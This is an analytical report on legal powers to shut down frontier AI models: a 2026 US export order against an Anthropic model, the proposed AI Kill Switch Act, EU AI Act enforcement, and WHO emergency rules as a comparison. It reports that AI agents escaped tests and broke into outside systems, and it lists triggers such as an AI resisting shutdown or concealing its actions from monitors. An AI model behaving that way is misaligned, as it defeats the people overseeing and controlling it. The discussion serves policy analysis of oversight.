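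That leaves access to the running model, which is what the order cut off. Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export regulations, and in a 2016 rule it said that potential access to a technology does not by itself release it. The Harvard essay considers a possible reply, that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities by sending it huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers. It counters that an expert can also laboriously reconstruct an ordinary program's source code from the version that computers run, yet the rule on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States exempts that version. In January 2026 the House of Representatives also passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to extend export controls to remote access. It would have had little reason to do so if existing law already covered remote access.

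Rozenshtein called the legal framework plausible on its face, but he was writing on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter. The Harvard essay, written with access to the letter's text, is more doubtful, and its argument about access is better. Whatever the order's legal merits, Anthropic faced criminal penalties if it misjudged the law, and it complied within hours. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic, sued on 23 June to have the order set aside. The government lifted the controls a week later.

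### What Executive Order 14409 authorizes

Ten days before the letter, President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are "covered frontier models". Agencies must also design a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.

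Under section 3(c) of the executive order, nothing in section 3 authorizes a mandatory license, preclearance or permit for new AI models. This stops an agency from relying on section 3 to create a license, but it doesn't ban licensing altogether, and section 5 preserves whatever powers agencies have under other laws. Commerce could therefore use the 2018 act without violating the order. Still, a company that needs federal permission before a foreigner may use its released model is, for most purposes, under a licensing requirement.

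Officials nonetheless accused Anthropic of failing to "honor" the executive order, as Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported. It is unclear what Anthropic failed to honor, since the order placed no duty on developers and agencies had until 1 August to design the voluntary framework. In July the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that this voluntary design leaves gaps if a major developer declines to take part.

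### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

The administration gave several reasons that do not fit together well. In the letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could get hold of the models. That might justify keeping certain foreigners out, which Anthropic said it was already doing for adversaries. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, emphasized the jailbreak, which he described as making a cyber weapon operable. He said Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or pull the model. But the order allowed access for Americans, and an American criminal could use a jailbreak as easily as a foreign criminal could. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) cites an official who said the model should also stay locked down until the government had strengthened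 its own systems, perhaps within weeks.

Anthropic objected to both the evidence and the procedure. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that officials had provided only verbal evidence and that the letter gave no details of the concern. The company understood the technique to be essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It later tested other models on the same material, and several weaker ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5.

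Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which has the most to gain from it, but there is some outside support. Katie Moussouris, who heads the security firm Luta Security and read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation, told Axios that the response seemed far out of line with the report's contents. Anthropic also reports that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. The government has disclosed no specific finding that contradicts this evidence. It also accepted a classifier aimed at one technique, along with promises about future conduct, which suggests that the flaw was narrow.

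None of this was clear on the Friday, though. Officials had an urgent warning from a company with strong commercial reasons to protect Anthropic, and the tests that undercut it took days or weeks. One source familiar with the government's thinking said a voluntary pause would have avoided the order. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, Zvi Mowshowitz denies that there was a jailbreak but still thinks Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down when asked. He also thinks the White House needs the power to demand this and deserves some deference in an emergency.

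On that view the order was defensible as an interim measure based on a first look at the evidence, but it lacked a date for the full decision and an independent body to make it. These omissions mattered more because the administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon had labeled the company a supply chain risk, and the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the export order. In August a federal judge ruled against the Pentagon's separate measures, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). That ruling does not prove that the export order was retaliation, but without a stated standard or a published finding, the government had no good way to show that it was not.

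### Users and governments abroad

The order legally bound one American company, but users around the world lost a product that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. British users lost access along with Chinese ones, even though the UK's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) noted that the loss also weakened the cyber capabilities of US allies.

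An "is informed" letter goes privately to the company concerned, so other governments had no notice of the order, no say in it and no way to appeal it. Anthropic and US officials held the talks that ended the ban. Lutnick and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, were both due at the G7 summit in France the following week, but Reuters expected the negotiation there to be between the two of them.

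Even if Anthropic had been able to check nationality, foreigners would still have lost both models, while Americans would have kept them. Because it could not, it shut the models down for everyone, which gave an American customer a reason to sue. Foreign users might have waited longer if the ban had affected only them. The order of restoration also suggests this, since US organizations got Mythos 5 back from 26 June, while Anthropic was still negotiating access for Glasswing's international partners four days later.

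The United States could do this because Anthropic's executives, staff and servers are within reach of its courts. It has no such power over a developer in China. It also could not recall a model whose weights are already public, since, as Reddie observes, nobody can practically contain their distribution. A state that hosts no frontier developer can at most block a model at home. The European Commission has a comparable power over a much larger market.

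OpenAI's experience that month shows that the US government needs little formality once a threat is credible. OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-5.6 until 9 July at the administration's request. Perez writes that it complied under protest, and that the government's leverage came from voluntary testing agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed theirs in 2024, and Microsoft, Google and xAI had joined by May 2026. No law obliged OpenAI to wait, but when the delay became public on 26 June, Fable 5 was still offline, and OpenAI could see what had happened to its rival for refusing. One person told Axios that the Anthropic letter had created "a de-facto licensing regime". An official said that anything at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration.

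A request of this kind is even harder for people outside the United States to contest than the June order. They cannot use a model that its developer has not released, and there is no legal decision for anyone to challenge.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Anthropic did not dispute that the government should have such a power. Days before the letter, Amodei had argued in an essay that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessors find unacceptably dangerous, with protections against favoritism and arbitrary decisions. Rozenshtein likewise wants Congress to set standards and a process if the government intends to switch frontier models on and off.

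The most detailed proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. The text on Lieu's website, dated 13 July, would apply to companies that offer AI systems to others and earn at least $500 million a year from them. It covers only systems developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million. Companies would have to maintain the technical means to stop such a system, cut off users or suspend particular accounts. They would also have to report a covered incident within 15 days of learning of it.

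After a covered incident, the secretary of homeland security could order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown. There are four kinds of incident:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut a system down
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage
- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
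- loss of control, meaning that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend

A company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, during which the order would stay in force. The secretary would then have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, after notice and a hearing.

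The act would not have authorized the June order. Amazon's researchers had persuaded a model to do something its safeguards should have blocked, which is misuse by a person and matches none of the four incidents. Lieu cited the July hacks as a reason for urgency in *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), but the bill might not cover those either. It excludes anything that happens within "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the Hugging Face intrusion began in a test. The government could argue that the test ended once the agents reached the public internet, since the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, but the bill leaves "other structured testing" undefined. The text is dated eight days before OpenAI disclosed the intrusion, which may explain the gap.

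Unlike the June procedure, the bill would define what triggers an order and give the company a route to court. Congress would receive a report on each order, and users, including those abroad, would be notified where practicable. Only the company could appeal, and the bill does not provide for informing or consulting other governments. It also does not limit how long an order can last.

Opponents object to the switch itself, as in an opinion piece in CyberScoop. They argue that a sudden shutdown could do serious damage if hospitals or power companies depend on the model, and that the means of shutting it down would be an attractive target for attackers. The bill would require the secretary to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and options such as moving users to a backup system, but only when writing the general rules on shutdown capability.

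The bill was introduced on 23 July as H.R. 9917, according to the official record of the U.S. House of Representatives. Congress had passed no law giving the federal government power to stop an AI system by early October, when Perez completed his study. Any bill that has not passed lapses when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

### Time limits and independent findings

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the secretary of homeland security would decide whether a covered incident had occurred, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. No court or outside expert would have to agree before an order took effect.

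The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, wants tighter limits on emergency powers because it worries that officials will declare an AI emergency before there is one. Its proposals cover state governors, whose emergency powers often apply to any "man-made" disaster and can include suspending regulations and commandeering private property. Cato wants declarations to require objective triggers, such as a finding by a technical body independent of the company involved, and not just a laboratory's internal warning that no outsider has scrutinized. A declaration would lapse unless the legislature ratified it within a short period, such as 14 days, and each renewal would need a new vote and new evidence. Cato draws on the COVID-19 pandemic, when states limited their governors' powers only after the governors had used them. Pennsylvania's voters, for example, capped declarations at 21 days in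 2021.

A 14-day limit on the June order would have forced a vote in Congress by 26 June, the day Lutnick partly relaxed the controls. The administration would have had to defend its evidence in public or let the order expire. The requirement for an independent finding is harder to reconcile with acting quickly. Cato says its reforms would leave a governor free to act in the first hours of a crisis, but that is true only if the technical body can report within hours. CAISI might have been able to do so in June because it had worked with Anthropic before. It is independent of the company, but as part of the Commerce Department it is not independent of the official who signed the order.

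## The European Commission's power to stop an AI model

The European Commission, the EU's executive, has the statutory power to order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model on the EU market. It can do so wherever the developer is based, and no member state has to agree. US officials had to improvise such a power in June 2026. The Commission also has an emergency rule for acting before an investigation is complete, although the rule's legal basis is doubtful. By early December 2026 it had sent developers questions but had not ordered any of them to take action on a model.

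### From guidance to enforceable duty

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024. Its duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. All providers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, reduce the risk of large-scale harm, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the Commission can designate other models. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the main dangers as chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

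These duties are short and general. A provider must assess and mitigate systemic risk, but the Act does not specify which tests are enough. The Code of Practice supplies that detail. According to *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (Bertuzzi, 2026), experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio drafted the Code, and the Commission endorsed it in 2025. Providers that do not sign must show that they meet their legal duties in some other way. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) notes that they can also expect more requests for information under the Commission's guidelines. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign any of it.

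The Commission can fine a company for breaching the Act, but not merely for departing from the Code. Still, a signatory that ignores its commitments under the Code loses its easiest proof of compliance with the Act, and the Commission must take those commitments into account when it sets a fine. An international body could copy this arrangement, with a treaty that states the duty briefly and technical details that experts revise as models change.

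During the first year, the AI Office, the Commission department responsible for these rules, mostly talked with providers about how to comply. It still prefers to start that way. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the European Commission calls technical dialogue a "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for when dialogue is not enough.

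### From an expert alert to a fine

Five articles of the Act set out the Commission's formal powers. Under Article 90, a case can begin with a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts whom the Commission appointed in June 2026. The panel can send an alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The alert must state the facts and reasons, and it needs a simple majority of the panel, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The alert allows the Commission to investigate after informing the AI Board, on which each member state has a representative, but it does not restrict the model.

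An alert resembles the independent technical finding that the Cato Institute wants before any emergency declaration, but the Commission can open an inquiry without an alert and can decline to act on one.

Under Article 91, the Commission can request a provider's documents and any other information it needs to check compliance, and the provider must reply. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the possible fines for false or incomplete answers.

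The AI Office can test a model itself under Article 92, after consulting the Board, if the documents are insufficient or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, a provider may have to open up its source code, weights and hosting infrastructure, and grant every level of access that its own employees have. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging that would reveal what the testers are doing. It may appoint outside experts, but it must consider whether they have had contracts with any provider in the previous 12 months. This could rule out some of the most experienced people, and Christoph already finds few qualified evaluators in the field.

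The power to stop a model is in Article 93. "Where necessary and appropriate", the Commission may request a provider to do any of three things:

- comply with its documentation and copyright duties, or with the duty of a non-EU provider to appoint a representative in the EU
- reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern"
- restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it

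The word "request" is misleading, because the Commission can fine a provider that does not comply. Oddly, the Commission must evaluate a model before it can demand safeguards, but the text does not require an evaluation before a withdrawal. A court would probably still expect strong evidence, since EU law requires any measure to be proportionate to its aim.

The AI Office may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter. Anthropic's promises to the US government in June, by contrast, remained voluntary.

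Article 101 allows fines of up to 3 percent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The €15 million ceiling applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million.

Obeying an order could cost more than the fine. Suppose the same developer earned a quarter of its revenue from EU customers of the model. Withdrawing the model would cost it €5 billion a year in sales, and the loss would exceed the €600 million fine in a little over six weeks. The company might prefer to pay the fine, unless it expected the Commission to fine it again for continuing to refuse.

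Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings, give the provider access to the file and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The Commission has five years from the infringement to act. Each investigative step restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years plus any time spent in court.

### Urgent orders under Article 5(3)

Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 mostly covers procedure, but Article 5(3) lets the Commission order interim measures against a provider, including keeping a model off the market, before opening formal proceedings. The case must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act protects. The Commission must also make a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that on a first look at the evidence, the provider appears to have broken the Act.

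The 21-day minimum applies to fines and would not in itself delay an order to withdraw a model. For those orders, Article 94 of the Act applies a rule from EU product law that gives the provider at least 10 working days to respond, unless the matter is too urgent to allow this.

| Route | What the Commission must show | Minimum time for the provider to respond |
|---|---|---|
| Fine (Article 101 of the Act) | An intentional or negligent infringement | 21 days after preliminary findings |
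| Restriction, withdrawal or recall (Article 93 of the Act) | That the measure is necessary and appropriate | 10 working days, or none before the order if the matter is too urgent |
| Interim measure (Article 5(3) of the regulation) | Urgency, a risk of serious damage and an apparent infringement | None stated |

On paper, the Commission could act as fast as the US Commerce Department did in June, and would do so under a published standard. But Article 5(3) shares one fault with the American letter, which is that it sets no expiry date for an order. Article 5(3) also sets no deadline for opening the full case. The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, requires the Commission to limit its interim orders to a specified period, though it can renew them.

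Article 5(3) also has a strange timing rule. Read literally, it applies only before the Commission opens proceedings, so if a danger became urgent during a formal investigation, the Commission would have to use Article 93 instead.

### Whether the AI Act supports the emergency power

The Commission adopted Regulation 2026/1755 as an implementing act under the AI Act. Under the EU treaties, an implementing act can add detail to a law but cannot create new powers. Articles 90 to 93 of the AI Act do not mention interim measures. The regulation cites two mandates from the Act. Article 92(6) covers arrangements for evaluating models, which has little to do with banning them. Article 101(6) covers arrangements and procedural safeguards for proceedings that may lead to a fine, but an order that takes a company's product off the market does little to safeguard the company, and Article 5(3) of the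 regulation applies before those proceedings begin.

The regulation's preamble and its article on scope both cover the rules on access, experts, hearings and time limits, but neither mentions interim measures. The Digital Services Act supports the same conclusion. In that act, the European Parliament and the member states put the interim power in the law itself, in wording close to that of Article 5(3), and they could have done the same in the AI Act.

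The Commission could reasonably cite *Camera Care*, a 1980 competition case in which the EU's Court of Justice allowed it to order interim measures although the regulation it was enforcing did not mention them. The court reasoned that without such measures, a company's conduct before the final decision could make the power to end an infringement useless. The same reasoning could apply to the power to withdraw a model. According to the Act's preamble, the Commission may also request measures before it opens proceedings, and Article 94 is written on the assumption that some measures will be too urgent for a prior hearing.

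These arguments support an urgent withdrawal under Article 93 better than they support a separate power in Article 5(3). The legislature plainly granted the Commission the Article 93 power, and the borrowed product rule would oblige the Commission to hear the provider as soon as possible after issuing the order and to review the order promptly. Article 5(3) adds the option of acting on an apparent infringement, which is the part most open to challenge.

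As adopted in 2024, Article 101 lists the conduct that the Commission can fine. The list includes failure to comply with a measure requested under Article 93, but not disobeying an interim measure. A developer that defied an order under Article 5(3) alone could argue that the Commission had no power to punish it for that. The Commission would have a stronger case if it cited both Article 5(3) and Article 93 in any emergency order.

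### Models still in internal testing

The intrusions of summer 2026 raised the question of whether any of these powers apply to an unreleased model. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. Anthropic disclosed in late July that its models had entered the systems of three outside organizations, also during tests. Lawyers cited in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) argue that the powers do not cover either company's incidents because the Act exempts research and testing before release.

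One official told reporters that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing but would apply them once a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* calls this a broad interpretation that could lead to the first court battles over the Act. Sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* suggested instead that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

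The official's interpretation is sensible policy, but the text of the Act gives it little support. A provider places a model on the market by supplying it to others for distribution or use in the course of business, which does not happen when an agent breaks into a server. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, so an escape does not count.

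The risk-assessment argument is stronger for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was apparently already on sale when it was tested, than for the unreleased prototype that did most of the damage. Sol's provider had a continuing duty to assess the model's risks, and an internal test that ends in a break-in is evidence of how well the provider did so.

Article 5(3) clearly allows the Commission to block a release, since it covers preventing a model from being made available. The Commission would still need an apparent infringement, but one can occur before release. For example, providers must notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, so a developer that concealed one would already be in breach. But blocking a release does not restrict a prototype that its developer never meant to sell. To make tests of that prototype safer, the Commission would have to demand better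 containment as a risk-reduction measure, and the developer could argue that the tests were exempt research.

### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. Mondaq's date of 29 August cannot be right, because Borak (2026) reported the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

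More than 30 companies received questions from the Commission. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, later said that about 10 companies with the most advanced models were asked about safety and about 20 were asked about copyright and training data. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that she confirmed OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese firms were among the recipients. The safety questions covered security, external evaluation and how providers monitor the use of their models. Virkkunen said the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

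The Commission then asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their own incidents. Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient, according to Constantin. A Commission spokesperson said the questions covered how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

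On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that month or in January. Two days later the Commission still said it had only sent requests and was assessing the replies, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. By then, 138 days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, there was no binding decision about any model.

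The comparison with the one-day American order is not entirely fair, because the intrusion was over when OpenAI disclosed it and the Commission had no enforcement powers for the first 12 of those days. The Commission has not yet faced an emergency in which a model on sale in the EU was about to do serious harm. Its record is better evidence about the ordinary procedure, which is slow. Christoph points to the first year of the Digital Services Act, when the Commission opened several cases against large platforms under the act but imposed no fines.

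Staffing is one reason to expect delay. Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the AI Office had 145 staff in July, including 38 in its AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance. The Commission has asked for 38 more posts in the 2027 budget. Christoph cites a report in which the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models alone by 2030.

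The office therefore depends heavily on what companies tell it. It is building its own secure test environments to change this, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Until those are ready, it may struggle to check a developer's account quickly enough for an emergency decision. In June, US officials could at least call on a government testing center that was already familiar with Anthropic's models.

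American political pressure may be another reason. In July the Commission fined Google €890 million under the EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large technology companies. President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, told Bertuzzi that Washington might also treat enforcement of the AI Act as an attack on US commercial interests. Bloomberg also expected the planned investigations to raise tensions.

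There is no direct evidence that this has slowed the AI cases, and the Google fine suggests the Commission will act against a large American company despite the threats. A small staff and an untested law would be enough to explain the slow pace. But an order to withdraw a leading American model would provoke the US government much more than a fine, and the US could retaliate with tariffs against states that had no vote on the order.

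### What member states gave up and what courts can review

Member states and the Commission share enforcement of the AI Act. Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, explains that the Commission alone supervises general-purpose models, while national authorities handle most other AI systems. The AI Office has since also taken over systems whose provider made the underlying model, such as a developer's own chatbot.

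A national government cannot veto an order to withdraw a frontier model, even to keep the model available for its hospitals, and it cannot issue such an order itself under the Act. Through the AI Board, governments have a right to be consulted before an evaluation and to be informed of orders. They also had some influence over the rules, since national ministers adopted the Act jointly with the European Parliament and a committee of national representatives gave a favorable opinion on Regulation 2026/1755, including Article 5(3).

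Most member states gained more than they lost by giving the Commission this power. Few of them host a frontier developer, and a small country threatening to exclude an American company would have little leverage compared with the EU, which could exclude it from the whole EU market. Many were also slow to use the powers they kept. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 appeared on the Commission's list of national contact points for the Act. France gave up more, because the Commission could order Mistral, which has its headquarters there, to withdraw a model. All member states kept control of AI used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, which the Act does not cover.

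A developer can challenge a binding order in the EU's General Court within two months, and can then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. The judges can annul an order if the Commission lacked the power to issue it, broke its procedures, got the facts wrong or acted disproportionately. They can also cancel, reduce or increase a fine. The developer could argue in the same case that Article 5(3) is itself unlawful, which is probably how a court would settle the question of its legal basis. EU judges usually check difficult technical judgments, such as how dangerous a model is, only for clear errors.

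An order stays in force while the developer challenges it in court, unless the court suspends it. The developer has to request a suspension separately and show that it would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable harm. Lost revenue alone rarely qualifies. An emergency order could therefore stay in force for a year or more before a judgment, which makes the lack of an expiry date in Article 5(3) more serious.

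Member states can also ask the court to annul an order, without having to show that it affects them. This is harder for customers, who must normally show that an order addressed to someone else concerns them directly and individually. Businesses that build products on a model have a formal right to complain to the AI Office about its provider, which helps them start a case but does not help them contest its result.

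### Why a model withdrawn in the EU can keep running elsewhere

Article 93 covers a model's availability on the EU market. A developer could obey a withdrawal order by blocking customers in the EU while still serving everyone else from the same servers. This is much easier than what the US government asked of Anthropic in June, because a company can estimate a user's location far more easily than it can check their nationality. Developers already treat Europe separately, and Bertuzzi expects some advanced models to launch there a few weeks later than in other markets.

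Blocking sales to European customers would not protect Europeans from a model that runs elsewhere. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in OpenAI's own tests, so a Commission ban on selling the model would not have stopped them from reaching a European server.

Orders to reduce a risk may have more effect abroad than orders to withdraw a model. If the Commission made a developer improve its test environment or retrain a model to refuse certain requests, the company would have little reason to keep a less safe version for other markets. Bertuzzi describes a similar "Brussels effect", in which global companies adopt EU standards everywhere. The effect depends on the developer wanting to stay in the EU. A developer with few European customers could leave, and the Commission would have trouble collecting a fine from a company with no assets in the EU.

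Virkkunen has said that incidents like the Hugging Face intrusion are often international and likely to recur. According to Uuk, the EU is seeking a worldwide agreement through the G7, the G20 and the UN, and officials hope the Democratic victory in the US midterm elections has made one more likely.

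## The World Health Organization: binding duties to report, advice on how to respond

Public health already has a worldwide agreement roughly like the one EU officials want for AI. The World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, adopted the current International Health Regulations in 2005, after the SARS epidemic exposed weaknesses in the older rules. The regulations bind 196 countries (European Commission, 2024). Governments must report a dangerous outbreak within 24 hours of assessing it, but they may reject WHO's advice on how to respond.

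### The duty to notify

WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) contains the current text of the regulations. Under Article 6, a state has 24 hours after assessing an event on its territory to notify WHO if the event may be an international emergency. It must also report the health measures it has taken in response. Because the deadline runs from the assessment, a government that is slow to detect an outbreak can still meet it.

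Officials use a decision tool in Annex 2 to work out what to report. They must report even a single case of smallpox, SARS, polio caused by the wild virus, or a new subtype of human influenza. For other events they answer four questions:

- Is the public health impact serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade?

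If officials answer yes to at least two of the questions, their country must notify the WHO of the event. Officials must always ask the questions about certain diseases, including cholera, yellow fever and Ebola, and about any other event of potential international concern, even one of unknown cause. Amendments adopted in 2024 added clusters of severe respiratory disease of unknown cause to this list, which is how COVID-19 first appeared. The AI escalation criteria of Gomez and colleagues follow the same model.

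WHO can act on media reports and other sources without waiting for the affected government, which must respond within 24 hours when WHO asks it to verify a report. Other states must, as far as practicable, report evidence of a danger abroad, such as an infected traveler. But WHO has no right to enter a country and investigate. If a government turns down WHO's offer to help assess an outbreak, WHO can at most share what it knows with other states.

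### Who declares an emergency

WHO's Director-General, currently Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, decides whether an event is a "public health emergency of international concern", meaning an extraordinary event that puts other states at risk through the spread of disease and may require a coordinated response. The Director-General must first consult the affected state. If the two still disagree after 48 hours, the question goes to an emergency committee of experts. The state may present its case to the committee, but it cannot postpone the meeting or veto the result. The Director-General makes the final decision and can go against the committee's advice. In July 2022 Tedros declared an emergency over mpox although most of the committee's members had advised against it.

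The 2024 amendments created a higher level of alert, the pandemic emergency, for diseases that are spreading widely and threatening to overwhelm health systems. Neither level lets WHO give orders. A declaration allows the Director-General to issue temporary recommendations on matters such as screening travelers. Article 1 of the regulations defines these as "non-binding advice", and they expire after three months unless the Director-General extends them. The US order against Anthropic and the European Commission's interim measures have no such time limit, though states need less protection from advice that doesn't bind them.

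### Why WHO's recommendations are not binding

*Emerging Trends in International Law Concerning Global Infectious Disease Control* describes WHO's early proposals for the 2005 regulations, which included a core obligation on states to apply the measures WHO recommended in an emergency. States left that obligation out of the final text. The issue returned during the negotiations on the 2024 amendments, when some governments proposed deleting the word "non-binding" from the definitions (PAHO, 2023). The word stayed in, and the regulations still affirm each state's sovereign right to make its own health laws.

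Governments have understandable reasons for keeping WHO's advice non-binding. Emergency health measures can involve closing borders, confining people and canceling public events, and voters hold their own government responsible for the results. The advice may also be wrong, or wrong for a particular country. In early 2020 WHO recommended against travel restrictions over COVID-19. *Canada’s response to international travel during COVID-19 pandemic* describes how the Canadian government followed that advice while some provincial premiers argued that the delay in restricting travel was helping the virus spread. If the recommendation had been binding, Canada would have had to keep its borders open even if the premiers had persuaded the federal government to close them.

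Ignoring a WHO recommendation is not in itself unlawful, but a state that does so may breach Article 43, which is binding. That article lets states go further than WHO advises, provided their measures do not restrict travel more than reasonably available alternatives that would give the protection they want. A state that refuses entry to travelers, or delays them for more than 24 hours, must give WHO its scientific reasons. ASIL Insights (2024) notes that WHO's recommendations can still serve as a benchmark for health measures. This gives them some legal relevance, because a state that departs from them has more to explain.

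The procedure after that is weak. WHO may ask the state to reconsider, and the state must review its measure within three months. An affected country may request consultations and then negotiate, but it can take the dispute to binding arbitration only if both sides have accepted this. The regulations provide no fines or sanctions, even for a government that fails to report an outbreak. The 2024 amendments created a committee to support implementation, but it must work in a "non-punitive" manner.

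### How long three declarations took

Part of the delay before an emergency declaration comes before WHO learns of the outbreak, and part comes after. The proportions differed greatly among these three cases.

| Outbreak | First known case | WHO knew by | Emergency declared | Days before WHO knew | Days from then to the declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ebola, West Africa | 28 December 2013 | 23 March 2014 | 8 August 2014 | Up to 85 | At least 138 |
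| COVID-19 | December 2019 | 31 December 2019 | 30 January 2020 | Up to 30 | 30 |
| Ebola, DR Congo and Uganda | 24 April 2026 | 5 May 2026 | 17 May 2026 | 11 | 12 |

WHO was responsible for most of the delay in responding to Ebola in West Africa. Almost three months passed between the first case, in a remote Guinean village, and WHO's announcement of the outbreak. WHO then took more than four months to declare an emergency, while the virus spread through neighboring countries. *A Critical Appraisal of the World Health Organization’s International Health Regulations (2005)* reports that later reviews were unanimously critical. Some argued that better preparation and a faster, more coordinated response might have prevented most of the 11,000 deaths.

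The Chinese authorities were responsible for the first delay with COVID-19. WHO learned of the outbreak from public sources. On 31 December its China office found a press release on the website of Wuhan's health commission, and its surveillance staff saw a media report about the same cases, according to Channels TV (2021). A later WHO account dates the first alerts to 30 December. WHO asked China for information on 1 January and received it on 3 January, although the regulations allow 24 hours for a reply.

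WHO's own delay came later. On 21 January it said there was evidence that the virus was passing between people, and its emergency committee met the next day, but Tedros did not declare an emergency until 30 January. An independent panel set up by WHO at its members' request concluded that the declaration could have come on 22 January, as The Week (2021) reported. On that view, WHO was clearly responsible for eight of the 30 days. Responsibility for the other 22 is harder to divide, because WHO was investigating but depended on China for much of its information.

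Health Policy Watch's *Sweeping Report on COVID Pandemic* reports that the panel called the alert system "too slow—and too meek". Its *Lacking Resources & Authority, WHO Was Too Slow To Act Against COVID-19* quotes the panel's co-chair Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, as saying that modern information systems detect possible outbreaks faster than formal reporting by governments. That criticism applies both to the design of the regulations and to how people used them in 2020. Yet an earlier declaration might have changed little, since many governments waited weeks after the actual one before taking strong measures.

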